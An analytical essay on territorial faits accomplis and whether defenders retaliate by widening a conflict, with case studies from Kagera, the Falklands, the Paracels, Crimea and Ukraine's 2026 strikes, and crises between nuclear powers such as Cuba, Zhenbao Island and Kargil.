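At the end of October 1978 the Ugandan army occupied the Kagera salient, about 1,800 square kilometres of north-western Tanzania between the border and the Kagera river. Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, announced that he had annexed it. Historians still argue about how far Amin planned the invasion, because parts of the Ugandan army were in mutiny and some of the first troops over the border may have been chasing deserters. Amin had some reason to expect a mediated settlement, since a border conflict with Tanzania in 1972 had ended in one and African governments strongly preferred to settle such disputes through the Organisation of African Unity.

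Tanzania had few troops nearby, and the Ugandans blew up the main bridge over the river. But the occupied area was on the Tanzanian mainland, and Tanzania had time to mobilise. President Julius Nyerere called up reservists and militia, refused to negotiate while Ugandan troops remained, and moved an army to the river. Amin announced a withdrawal in mid-November, and by early December Tanzania had recovered the salient against fairly light resistance.

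The seizure had therefore failed before Tanzania marched on Kampala. Nyerere widened the war to deal with what Amin might do next. He wanted the Organisation of African Unity to condemn the invasion, and wanted Uganda to renounce its claim and pay compensation. He got none of this, and Ugandan guns could still fire on Tanzania from high ground just over the border. Tanzanian troops took that ground in January 1979 and captured the towns of Masaka and Mbarara in February.

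Nyerere seems to have hoped to stop there and let Ugandan exiles and mutineers overthrow Amin. The exiles were too weak, and Libya then sent troops to save Amin. The Tanzanians defeated a mixed Libyan and Ugandan force in March and entered Kampala in April.

Tanzania went beyond a limited reply and overthrew the challenger's government by brute force. It could do so because Amin's army was falling apart and no great power would fight for him. The war is commonly estimated to have cost Tanzania, one of the world's poorest countries, about $500 million, and its army had to stay in Uganda for two more years. Several African governments also objected that Tanzania, like Amin, had broken the rule against invading a neighbour.

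After December the salient was no longer at stake. Everything Tanzania spent on the war from January onwards went towards removing the threat of further losses (F in the earlier worked example), and this was more than it had spent on getting the territory back.

### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina's military government did not expect to fight for the Falklands. Britain had announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only naval vessel regularly in the area, and was planning to sell an aircraft carrier. The islands had about 1,800 inhabitants and lay 8,000 miles from Britain. The junta also thought that Washington, which wanted its help in Central America, would stay neutral. When a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the island of South Georgia grew into a crisis, the junta brought forward an invasion it had tentatively planned for later in the year, and its forces landed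 on 2 April.

Argentina may have lost the islands because of that haste. A few months later the southern winter would have made a landing much harder, and Britain might have had fewer ships to send. In April both British carriers were available, and the first ships sailed within three days.

Distance affected both sides. Britain could use Ascension Island, halfway down the Atlantic, as a staging post, and the United States supplied fuel and the newest air-to-air missiles. Argentina had put more than 10,000 troops on the islands but had not lengthened the runway at Stanley enough to base its fast jets there. The jets therefore had to fly some 400 miles from the mainland and could spend only minutes over the British fleet. Argentina also kept some of its best mountain troops on the border with Chile, because the two countries had nearly gone to war in 1978 and Chile might have widened the conflict.

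British troops landed on 21 May and the garrison surrendered on 14 June, but the victory was narrow. Britain lost six ships and 255 servicemen, and several bombs that hit other ships failed to explode. Losing a carrier could have ended the campaign.

Britain did extend the conflict in some ways. It froze Argentine assets in London, and the European Community banned Argentine imports. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the 200-mile exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands, killing 323 men. Argentina's larger warships then stayed close to their own coast for the rest of the war, so an attack just beyond the disputed area directly helped the local campaign. The sinking also damaged Britain's standing in Europe, where some governments became reluctant to renew the import ban.

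Britain's legal case rested on self-defence and on a United Nations resolution demanding Argentine withdrawal, both of which concerned the islands rather than the mainland. Bombing Argentine cities or airfields would have strained American support and given Latin American governments, most of which backed Argentina's claim, a reason to do more than issue statements. It would also have been difficult, since Britain needed a chain of tanker aircraft to get a single bomber to Stanley in its first long-range raid there.

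British commanders nevertheless came close to attacking the mainland. They planned to land special forces at the Río Grande air base to destroy the jets that carried Exocet anti-ship missiles. A reconnaissance party went ahead in mid-May, but its helicopter ended up burnt out in Chile, and the raid never took place. Britain seems to have held back from the mainland partly out of political caution and partly because the attack that would have helped most looked likely to fail. Argentina likewise sent a team to sink a British warship at Gibraltar, but Spanish police arrested the men before they could act.

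### The Paracels, 1974

In January 1974 China held the eastern half of the Paracels, a group of small islands in the South China Sea, and South Vietnam held the western half. Chinese fishermen and militia appeared on some of the western islands, and South Vietnam sent warships and landing parties to remove them. On 19 January the two navies fought a short battle in which South Vietnam lost a ship and more than fifty men. China landed troops the next day and took the remaining islands.

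South Vietnam had little chance of retaking the Paracels. Chinese aircraft on Hainan could reach the islands, while South Vietnam's own fighters could have spent only a short time over them. It prepared an air strike from Da Nang but called it off. It had no means of hurting China anywhere else. It was also still at war with North Vietnam, which threatened its existence, and losing ships and aircraft in the Paracels would have weakened it in that war.

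South Vietnam's ally, the United States, could easily have widened the conflict, since its Seventh Fleet was far stronger than the Chinese navy. But it had withdrawn its troops from Vietnam the year before and was improving relations with China, and it declined to help. China could reasonably have predicted that. A strong ally that does not want to fight is of almost no help to a defender in this position.

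South Vietnam never recognised the loss of the Paracels. Fearing further seizures, it soon strengthened its hold on the Spratly Islands further south by putting garrisons on several of them, a much smaller undertaking than a counter-attack. South Vietnam ceased to exist in 1975. China has kept the Paracels for more than half a century, and in 1988 it took reefs in the Spratlys from a united Vietnam after a clash in which 64 Vietnamese died.

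### Crimea, 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea was much larger. By Colas's count, Russia gained 10,000 square miles, two million people and nearly all of Ukraine's navy, with one Ukrainian casualty. The seizure was also hasty. The fall of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, in February 2014 appears to have surprised Vladimir Putin, who had invested heavily in him. According to *Salami Tactics*, Putin then moved to save the parts of Ukraine he valued most. Soldiers without insignia set up checkpoints between Crimea and the mainland and quickly took the regional parliament, the airports and the military bases.

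Ukraine's interim government told its forces in Crimea not to resist. It had no promise of American military help, and it feared that sending reinforcements would give Russia a pretext for a broader invasion. Russian troops had gathered near Ukraine's eastern border, and Ukraine might have lost much more than Crimea if it had fought. The challenger's ability to widen the war therefore mattered most in those weeks.

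The American government ruled out force almost at once. "We don't need a war," President Barack Obama said. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, and the G8 group of large economies suspended Russia. Sanctions are a mild way of widening a conflict, and these were poorly suited to recovering Crimea. From 2015 the European Union tied its most important economic sanctions to a peace agreement for eastern Ukraine, where Russia had begun backing an armed revolt weeks after the annexation. If Russia had complied in full, it could have kept Crimea and still had those sanctions lifted.

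Despite Ukraine's restraint, Russia fought on in the east and in February 2022 launched a full-scale invasion, partly from Crimea. Resistance in 2014 might have brought the larger war eight years earlier, when Ukraine's army was in much worse condition. If so, accepting the loss gave Ukraine time it badly needed.

### Ukraine's wider war and the strikes at Benghazi

Once the invasion had begun, Ukraine had much less reason to avoid provoking Russia, because Russia was already doing most of what Ukraine had feared. Ukraine also gained weapons it had lacked in 2014. In April 2022 its missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. By 2024 missiles and sea drones (small, remotely piloted boats packed with explosives) had forced many Russian warships out of Sevastopol, according to a Russian-appointed official cited in Hindustan Times' *The sinking of a Russian warship in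 Libya and Ukraine’s drone strikes*. Russia still holds the naval base there, one of its main gains from 2014, but can no longer use it freely.

Ukraine also tried seizing land to trade. In August 2024 it invaded Russia's Kursk region and captured several hundred square miles. The following February President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to exchange the land for Ukrainian territory, and the Kremlin refused. Captured land has little bargaining value if the other side thinks it can soon retake it by force, and by the spring of 2025 Russia had retaken nearly all of the land in Kursk with the help of North Korean troops.

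Ukraine then struck further away. In June 2025 it hit aircraft at air bases across Russia with drones launched from trucks. That December it used aerial drones against a Russian-linked oil tanker in the Mediterranean for the first time, as The Independent's *Ukraine launches attack on Russian ‘shadow’ tanker in Mediterranean* reported. Putin had threatened to cut Ukraine off from the Black Sea in response to earlier attacks on tankers.

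On 17 November 2026 Ukraine brought down the main road arch of the bridge between Russia and Crimea. The operation had seven stages and began with weeks of strikes on air defences, according to Texas Public Radio's *Ukraine strikes major Russian bridge with drones and missiles* (2026). Train service partly resumed soon afterwards. The bridge was once a key supply route for Russian forces in Ukraine, but they now rely more on a land corridor through parts of eastern and southern Ukraine captured since the full-scale war began in 2022, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine cripples Crimean road bridge in blow to Putin* (2026). That corridor also reaches Crimea, so Russia's later and much larger seizure of land has made Crimea easier to supply.

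Five days later Ukrainian sea drones attacked two Russian ships in Libya, about 2,400 kilometres from the front. They sank the *Merkury*, a corvette commissioned in 2023, at the naval base in Benghazi, and hit the *Angara*, a cargo ship under sanctions for carrying arms, off the coast. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine claims strikes on two Russian boats off Libya* (2026), Zelensky said Ukraine used seven drones, and Ukraine's security service said a larger vessel had carried them close to the target. In CBS News' *Russian warship struck by suspected Ukrainian sea drones at Benghazi naval base*, however, Libyan officials said the drones came from a base that Ukrainian forces run in western Libya.

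Irish, Saul and Balmforth reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Russian military flotilla bound for Libya turns around after warship sunk*, that a second Russian convoy turned back near the Strait of Sicily on the day of the strike. The convoy, escorted by a frigate, was carrying military vehicles, possibly for Russian forces in West Africa. The strike therefore changed Russia's behaviour, but in an area of foreign policy that has little to do with Crimea, and Russia withdrew no soldiers from the peninsula as a result.

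The operation also harmed third parties. Two Libyan naval officers died of their wounds. Both of Libya's rival governments protested, and the one in Tripoli, which Ukraine had reportedly been working with in secret, recalled its ambassador from Kyiv. Ukraine's foreign minister expressed regret for "unintended" consequences, and Zelensky said that Ukraine wanted no escalation in Libya, according to Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy says Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line*. Italy's foreign minister said that Rome opposed the operation and had not known about it, according to a commentary from AMAC, an American membership organisation. Because Ukraine depends on European money and weapons, such opposition may limit how often it can carry out similar operations.

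Russia's response has so far been mostly verbal. It already bombs Ukrainian cities every night, so it has few conventional threats left to add. Arab News' *Could divided Libya become a new front in the Russia-Ukraine war?* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, warned of "highly painful consequences" for Kyiv and said Russia would continue its present course. UNN's *Russia demands explanations from Libya and Albania* reports that Moscow also demanded explanations from both countries, which it accused of letting Ukraine use their territory.

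None of this has brought Russia closer to leaving. After the attack on the bridge, Russia rejected a proposal to stop strikes on energy sites and Black Sea shipping, according to *Zelensky Says He Is Making a ‘Very Big Compromise’ to Putin* (Cook, 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Zelensky offered to freeze the war along the current front line, which would leave Russia in control of about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, but he still refused to recognise the annexation.

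Whether the seizure of Crimea held depends on when the crisis ended. If it ended with the annexation in March 2014, the seizure held, and Russia has kept the peninsula for more than twelve years. But fighting began in eastern Ukraine within weeks and never fully stopped, so one can also treat the annexation as the start of a war that is still going on, in which case the outcome is undecided. The first reading fits the 2014 decision better, because Putin had got what he moved to take and Ukraine had stopped contesting it on the ground. Most of the later losses followed from the separate decision to invade in 2022, so attributing all of them to the seizure of Crimea would be misleading, although Russia might not have invaded had 2014 gone badly.

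### What separated the gains that held from those that failed

| Case | Defender's chance of retaking the place directly | What the defender did elsewhere | Who had it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashmir 1965 | Uncertain, with a supply road in danger | Invaded Pakistani Punjab | India, after an exchange of captured land |
| Paracels 1974 | Very poor | Nothing against China | China |
| Kagera 1978–79 | Good after mobilisation | Overthrew the Ugandan government | Tanzania |
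| Falklands 1982 | Fair, at high risk | Froze assets and sank a cruiser near the exclusion zone | Britain |
| Crimea 2014 | Very poor | Nothing until 2022, while allies imposed sanctions | Russia |

The defender's military strength in the disputed territory fits these outcomes best. Tanzania and Britain could send enough force to retake the territory they had lost, and did so, while South Vietnam and Ukraine could not. In Kashmir, India already had a large army in place, and its offensive in Punjab helped that army hold its ground.

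The value of the territory only partly explains whether defenders accepted its loss. The Paracels were small and had no settled population, and South Vietnam let them go, but Ukraine also did not use force to keep Crimea in 2014, though Crimea mattered enormously to it. Value did affect how much defenders were prepared to lose when they had some chance of winning. Britain would hardly have risked its carriers for the Falklands if nobody had lived there.

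Fear of further seizures led Tanzania to advance to Kampala after the salient was already safe, but it led Ukraine to hold its fire in 2014 because resistance was likely to provoke the seizure it feared. In Maass's model, the prospect of future losses is a reason to retaliate. Ukraine's decision suggests that the same prospect can equally be a reason not to retaliate when the challenger has an army waiting on the border.

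Kashmir is the only one of the five cases in which an attack elsewhere clearly helped to undo the seizure. The second front was close to the first, Pakistan needed the same troops for both, and Lahore was worth much more to it than Akhnur. Benghazi has none of these features. Russia could lose every ship it sends to Libya and still garrison Crimea. Widening seems to have worked in 1965 because it put pressure on the forces making the seizure, but it also brought on a general land war that India could have lost.

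The ability to widen a conflict may still matter in crises like the other four, because five cases are too few to separate four overlapping explanations. Britain, for example, had a strong navy, a stake it valued and American help. Writers also return to these crises because they were dramatic or ended clearly, while a dispute in which the defender quietly gave up a reef leaves far fewer documents.

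Like the statistics, these cases leave out challengers deterred by the prospect of a wider war. Pakistan is included only because it did not believe India's threat to open a front in Punjab.

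## Crises between nuclear powers

A state that widens a conflict with another nuclear power risks a far larger loss than Britain or Tanzania did. Altman noted in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) that nuclear powers had fought each other only twice, when China and the Soviet Union clashed over Zhenbao Island in 1969 and when India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 stopped short of a battle, but most historians think it came closer to nuclear war than either of those conflicts.

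### Cuba, 1962

In the spring of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a chronology of decisions on both sides, treats the deployment as his own initiative. Cuba agreed to it, so he took no territory, but the United States had not consented. In September, President John F. Kennedy publicly warned against placing offensive missiles on the island, and Soviet officials denied any such plan. Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles in November, after the American congressional elections, when they would be ready to fire.

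The plan's weakness was that shipping dozens of missiles and some 40,000 troops across the Atlantic took months. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the unfinished sites. Neither Khrushchev nor the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, knew of the discovery, which Prologue Magazine calls the Americans' one great advantage. Kennedy had almost a week to choose a response in secret.

President Kennedy's advisers, known as ExComm, hardly considered accepting the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the missiles did "not at all" alter the strategic balance, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. According to Prologue Magazine, ExComm still found the missiles politically unacceptable. An outsider judging only by the number of warheads might well have predicted that the United States would accept them.

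On the first day McNamara laid out three courses, according to George Washington University. The United States could approach Castro, Khrushchev and its allies openly; combine surveillance with a blockade against further weapons; or attack, starting with an air strike on the missiles. Kennedy told the group to argue without him in the room. In an account published by the Arms Control Association, a participant said Kennedy wanted no recommendation until his advisers either agreed unanimously or clearly could not agree, and credited that instruction with preventing a hasty response.

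An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers, and the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, so the United States would probably have had to invade as well. American planners did not know that the Soviet troops in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons. A blockade kept the longer-range missiles from arriving, although it could not remove the missiles already there. It also left Khrushchev to decide whether his ships would test it, much as in Schelling's account of blockades. Kennedy announced it on 22 October, and the Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back.

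#### Berlin and Turkey

The United States had overwhelming strength around Cuba, but the Soviet Union, the challenger in this crisis, had the better option elsewhere because it had overwhelming strength around West Berlin. The two governments had confronted each other in 1961 over that Western-held city deep inside East Germany. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of recent scholarship, names that confrontation among the events that shaped how both leaders behaved in 1962.

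Kennedy constantly worried that the Soviets would retaliate in Berlin. On 19 October he told the Joint Chiefs that an attack on Cuba would give Khrushchev an excuse to take the city, and that the only effective response would be nuclear weapons. The Soviets could also answer a blockade of Cuba with a blockade of Berlin. General Curtis LeMay, who headed the Air Force, argued instead that weakness over Cuba would encourage the Soviets to push in Berlin. Kennedy's view prevailed, and his fear for Berlin counted heavily against the air strike.

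Khrushchev did not respond to the blockade of Cuba by moving against West Berlin. Oleg Troyanovsky, his foreign-policy assistant, later recalled that when a deputy foreign minister suggested putting pressure on the city, Khrushchev snapped that he was trying to get out of one adventure and did not need another. He could have taken West Berlin, but American troops were there and he had good reason to think that Washington would fight. The risk of a conflict over Berlin therefore restrained Khrushchev as well as Kennedy, who could not defend the city.

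Turkey was the other place the crisis could have spread to. In October 1959 the United States and Turkey had agreed to deploy 15 nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles there, according to Chang and Kornbluh (1998). On 27 October 1962 McNamara told his colleagues that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiters. He said NATO would then have to respond at least against Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea, and he thought even that minimum response would be extremely dangerous.

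That day Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters. In the evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, warned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the bases in Cuba if the Soviet Union did not. He also promised that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. In public, Washington pledged only not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day, and the Jupiters were gone by the following April. Klein pointed out that the secret promise makes Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark that "the other fellow just blinked" too one-sided.

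The Soviet missile deployment in Cuba did not hold. How badly Khrushchev did depends on what he wanted. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, why he had placed the missiles and then withdrawn them; the Cold War International History Project (2024) published the conversation. According to the National Security Archive, American files on covert operations against Castro support the Soviet claim that the missiles were there mainly to protect Cuba from invasion. If that was the aim, the American pledge not to invade gave Khrushchev a good part of what he wanted. He got very little if he wanted to correct the Soviet Union's large inferiority in long-range missiles.

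The removal of American missiles from Turkey helped settle the Cuban missile crisis without an attack on those missiles. The trade was easy to understand because the American deployment in Turkey and the Soviet deployment in Cuba were so alike. That similarity met Schelling's requirement of connectedness, which a threat to Berlin would not have done. Secrecy let Kennedy make a concession in another region without appearing to reward the Soviet deployment, but it also misled a generation of officials about what had ended the crisis.

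Both leaders also came close to losing control. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Schram's model assumes accidents of this sort, and these happened before anyone had begun a war.

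### Zhenbao Island, 1969

Zhenbao, which Russians call Damansky, was an uninhabited island in the Ussuri river, about 100 metres from the Chinese bank and 400 from the Soviet one. Both countries claimed it, and their border guards had clashed there for years with shouting, brawls and fire hoses.

On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao Island. In the morning a smaller group marched openly across the ice, and when Soviet guards came out to turn them back, the Chinese opened fire. They killed 31, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010). Each government blamed the other, and for decades some Western writers accepted the Chinese version. For *Return to Zhenbao Island*, Goldstein interviewed 11 Russian and 7 Chinese specialists in 2000 and found that both groups regarded the attack as a planned Chinese ambush.

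The operation was an unusual fait accompli because China was not trying to garrison the island that day. Its troops had orders to win quickly, avoid getting entangled and withdraw. Gerson argued that the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, wanted to deter a Soviet attack by showing that China would fight, after a large Soviet build-up on the border and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Goldstein doubted that Czechoslovakia explained much, since even NATO governments, which were far closer, saw no need to review their strategy. On either account, Mao was betting that the Soviet Union would not widen the conflict, as a fait accompli requires. The premier, Zhou Enlai, told the regional commander that China was fighting a local border war and did not want to expand it.

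#### The Soviet reply

The first reply was local. On 15 March the two armies fought for nine hours on and around the island. By most accounts the Soviets began the fighting. The Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, about 10,000 artillery rounds, and a rocket launcher that they had never fired in battle. Mao then told his army to stop fighting.

Moscow did not want a war either, and tried to bring China to talks. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, telephoned Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to put him through. Soviet radio also broadcast the range of Soviet nuclear missiles to China in Mandarin. Zhou dismissed all this as an empty show of strength. In May China said it would negotiate, but only if Moscow first admitted that the treaties that set the border were unequal, which it had refused to do in 1964.

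The Soviets then moved the fighting to ground that suited them better. On 13 August they ambushed a Chinese force at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, almost 4,000 kilometres west of Zhenbao. Gerson put the Chinese dead at 38, while Radchenko, in *The Island That Changed History*, counted 21 Chinese and two Soviet dead. Goldstein quoted Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, who noticed on a map that the clashes in Xinjiang were a few miles from a Soviet railhead and several hundred from any Chinese one. Xinjiang also contained China's nuclear test site and other nuclear facilities. A Soviet official said the attack was a signal that China could not keep getting away with provocations.

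Tielieketi is a clear case of widening, since the Soviets struck in a distant sector without using heavier weapons than before. The attack surprised Mao, who as late as July seems to have agreed with four senior marshals that a major war was unlikely.

#### The nuclear hints

Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The National Security Archive, which published the record of the conversation, identifies Davydov as a KGB officer. Moscow put similar questions to foreign Communist parties. On 27 August Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, told reporters about those questions but did not mention the approach to Washington.

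China's leaders reacted that day by setting up a group to plan evacuations, and the next day they ordered mobilisation in the border provinces. On 11 September Zhou met Kosygin at Beijing airport, and formal border talks began on 20 October. Gerson called this a rare case of successful nuclear compellence. He thought China had ignored the broadcasts because anyone can make a threat on the radio, but a government that asks others how they would react to an attack appears to be planning one.

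The timing supports that reading, but the ambush in Xinjiang, the Soviet bomber exercises against mock Chinese targets and the questions to foreign governments all fell within about three months, and the main archives in both countries remain largely closed. Gerson gave most weight to the questions to foreign governments. He found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously intended a nuclear strike, and they may have been bluffing throughout.

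China, the weaker nuclear power, sought to discourage a Soviet nuclear attack by threatening to widen the conflict into a long ground war fought by 700 million people. Its leaders did not rely on their own nuclear weapons. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, which a first strike could have destroyed, and Mao had told a visitor in 1968 that his country was in a sense still non-nuclear. The threat of a ground war worried Moscow because a mass invasion could have cut the Trans-Siberian Railway, which runs close to the border.

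The Soviet threats worked, but they also frightened Chinese leaders enough to create a risk of nuclear launch that Moscow surely did not intend. Chinese leaders convinced themselves three times that an attack was imminent: when Kosygin flew in, on the national holiday of 1 October, and when the Soviet negotiators arrived. Mao and most of the leadership left Beijing. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert without asking Mao first. It was the only such alert in their history, and the order covered a type of missile that was not yet operational. A frightened government with a few vulnerable missiles might have fired them on a false report.

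#### Who held what afterwards

Accounts conflict over who controlled Zhenbao (Damansky) Island after the March fighting. Harvard University's *Damansky Island Conflict* reports that Soviet border forces kept control, whereas Weapons and Warfare reports that the island remained under Chinese control. The best evidence is the CIA's *Chinese Trenching Activity in the Damansky (Chen-pao) Island Area* (2011), a declassified study of overhead imagery, which found that most of the main Chinese trench lines on the island and the adjacent shore existed by early September 1969. Chinese soldiers were therefore probably holding at least part of the island when the talks began, regardless of who held it in March.

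Neither army kept any of the other side's undisputed territory. A 1991 border agreement assigned the island to China, and a 2004 accord settled the last disputed river islands, as Maxwell described in *How the Sino-Russian Boundary Conflict Was Finally Settled*. The Soviet Union got China to stop shooting and negotiate, but it did not get the island. Negotiating was also a much smaller concession for China than leaving the island would have been, and China kept pressing its claims through decades of negotiations.

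A defender that widens a conflict can push the challenger to seek a powerful partner. Soviet pressure on China had this effect, which harmed Moscow for years. According to Radchenko, the marshals whom Mao asked for advice suggested that China mend its relations with the United States. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972.

### Kargil, 1999

Indian troops used to leave their most exposed posts at Kargil, in the mountains of Indian-held Kashmir, for the winter. During the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which separates the two armies in Kashmir, and moved into the unguarded areas (The Diplomat, 2019). Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants. From the heights they could fire on the main road to Ladakh and to the Siachen Glacier, which India had itself seized in 1984. Indian officials didn't grasp the scale of the intrusion until May.

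India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. Many historians believe that the planners, a small group of generals around Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, expected those weapons to keep India from attacking anywhere else. In this view, they also expected foreign governments to hurry to impose a ceasefire while Pakistan still held the heights.

The evidence for that belief is mixed. Benazir Bhutto said she had rejected a similar plan as prime minister in the 1990s, so the idea predated the tests, though Pakistan acted on it only after them. Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999. But he had an obvious interest in denying that he had risked nuclear war, and his plan required only that India and the United States fear one.

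Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee kept India's response local, ordering the armed forces to clear the heights without crossing the Line of Control. Infantry therefore had to climb steep ridges under fire, when it might otherwise have cut the Pakistani supply routes from behind. The air force lost two fighters and a helicopter in its first three days. Lambeth (2012) puts the fighting at 74 days and the casualties at more than a thousand on each side. But India was winning, and by 4 July it had retaken Tololing and Tiger Hill, two of the most important positions above the road.

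India also prepared to widen the conflict. The army moved strike formations towards the border, and the navy gathered in the northern Arabian Sea, where it could threaten oil shipments to Karachi. In mid-June Vajpayee's national security adviser told his American counterpart that India might not be able to hold back for long. According to *The Kargil Conflict*, Indian troops came within days of opening another front across the Line of Control.

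Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July to ask for help. President Bill Clinton refused to do anything about Kashmir until Pakistan withdrew. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide who attended the meeting, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons for possible use, and that Sharif seemed unaware of this when Clinton asked. Pakistani officials have denied the preparations. Sharif agreed to pull the troops back, and by the end of July India had recovered nearly all the ground. Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October.

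At an event reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Lambeth credited much of India's success in avoiding escalation to the order not to cross the line. He also thought India's conventional superiority had discouraged Pakistan from opening more fronts. On that view, India's ability to fight elsewhere was useful even though India never used it, because it kept Pakistan from widening the war to relieve its men on the ridges.

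India had reasons for caution besides nuclear weapons. Foreign governments supported it largely because it stayed on its own side of the line, and crossing would have put that support at risk. Its local attack was also succeeding. If the local counter-attack's chance of success in the worked example rises from 30% to 70% and nothing else changes, the counter-attack is worth 0.7 × 15 − 8, or +2.5, while widening with a 10% risk of general war is worth −5. A defender in that position would fight for the ridges even if it were quite willing to take risks. It is much harder to say what India would have done if its infantry had still been stuck in August.

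### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Tellis, Fair and Medby studied Indian and Pakistani accounts of Kargil and concluded that nuclear weapons might not significantly reduce the competition between the two states. India struck farther in later crises. It sent soldiers on short raids across the Line of Control in 2016, and its aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan proper in 2019.

The 2025 crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India first suspended a 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus basin's rivers, which widened the conflict without force. On 7 May it fired missiles at nine sites, some in Pakistan's Punjab, which it had not struck since the 1971 war. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides sent drones. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the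 Pakistani army's headquarters. Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return, and a ceasefire followed that afternoon. The United States said it had brokered the ceasefire, but India said the two armies had arranged it directly.

Nobody seized territory in May 2025, so the conflict cannot show whether a fait accompli would have held, but it does show that India no longer treats the Line of Control, or even the international border, as a limit on its retaliation. India was more cautious than in 1999 in one respect, which was that it kept its ground forces at home. Long-range missiles and drones allowed it to strike deep inside Pakistan without sending troops who could get stuck there or take land that Pakistan would feel bound to recover. A four-day conflict also leaves less time for the accidents that Schram described, although missiles landing near a nuclear power's army headquarters create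 more ways for them to start.

### Three readings of the same crises

The crises support only a narrow version of the claim that nuclear weapons protect the challenger. That claim is the usual form of the stability-instability paradox, and Pakistan's planners seem to have believed something like it. Pakistan's own territory was safe from Indian ground attack in 1999, and so was the Soviet homeland in 1962, but Pakistan lost the ridges it had seized and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. In 2025, Pakistan's arsenal did not stop India from hitting its air bases.

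Zhenbao fits this reading worst, although China, the challenger, probably did better there than the challengers in the other cases. Gerson found that nuclear weapons played almost no part in China's decision to attack, and that China's leaders had little faith in them afterwards. He added that Moscow may have assumed China was bold because it had the bomb, and warned that a defender that makes this mistake can bring nuclear threats into a dispute that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

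Alternatively, nuclear weapons may restrain the defender from widening a conflict. India invaded Pakistani Punjab in 1965 but stayed on its side of the Line of Control in 1999, and the most obvious difference between the two wars is that both countries had nuclear weapons by 1999. The Cuban missile crisis is a weaker test. The records of Kennedy's meetings show that he raised his worry about Berlin before he chose a response, which is good evidence for nuclear restraint in general. But he feared that the Soviet Union would widen the conflict, and he had little need to widen it himself.

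Nuclear weapons were not the only difference between India's wars with Pakistan in 1965 and 1999. In 1965 a Pakistani armoured advance threatened to cut off Indian forces in Kashmir, whereas in 1999 India faced light infantry on ridges that it could retake. The Soviet attack in Xinjiang in 1969 and the Indian strikes on Pakistan in 2025 count against any general rule that nuclear-armed states keep their replies local. Such states do seem to avoid large invasions of each other's undisputed territory, and none has answered another that way since 1969.

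The third reading is that nuclear danger makes a defender's threat to widen a conflict more effective, because nobody can be sure where a wider war would stop. The strongest evidence for this is China's agreement to talk in 1969, although the Soviet threat became persuasive only after Soviet troops had attacked in another sector and foreigners had confirmed that Moscow was asking about a strike. The Cuban missile crisis supports this reading less than its reputation suggests. Robert Kennedy delivered a threat to attack the missile bases themselves, which would have reversed the Soviet move locally rather than widened the conflict. The possibility that such an attack would lead to something worse still mattered, as it does in Kilgour and Zagare's model.

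At Kargil, India's threat to widen the war worked partly through the United States. It was enough for Clinton to believe that India might cross the Line of Control, even if Musharraf was not convinced that it would. Clinton wanted to prevent a nuclear war in South Asia, so he put pressure on Sharif. Pakistan had hoped that the same fear would make Washington impose a ceasefire on India. Outsiders who fear a wider war will press one side or the other, and in 1999 they pressed the side that had crossed the line. If India had already invaded, they might have pressed India instead.

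The defender's local strength explains the results at least as well as any of these readings. The United States could have destroyed or overrun the bases in Cuba, India was already retaking the ridges at Kargil, and both challengers withdrew. The Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China and used its options for widening the conflict more aggressively than the United States or India did. But Zhenbao was within range of Chinese guns on the riverbank, and the Soviets ended up negotiating while Chinese troops dug trenches on the island.

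## Iran and Venezuela: limited strikes, seizures and a wider war

The United States attacked Iran twice in just over eight months. In June 2025 it bombed three nuclear sites, and Iran gave advance warning before firing a single missile salvo at an American base in response. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack by killing Iran's supreme leader, and Iran spread the war to 14 countries in six days. Because the opponents were the same, the two wars allow an unusually close comparison for studying what makes a state willing to widen a conflict.

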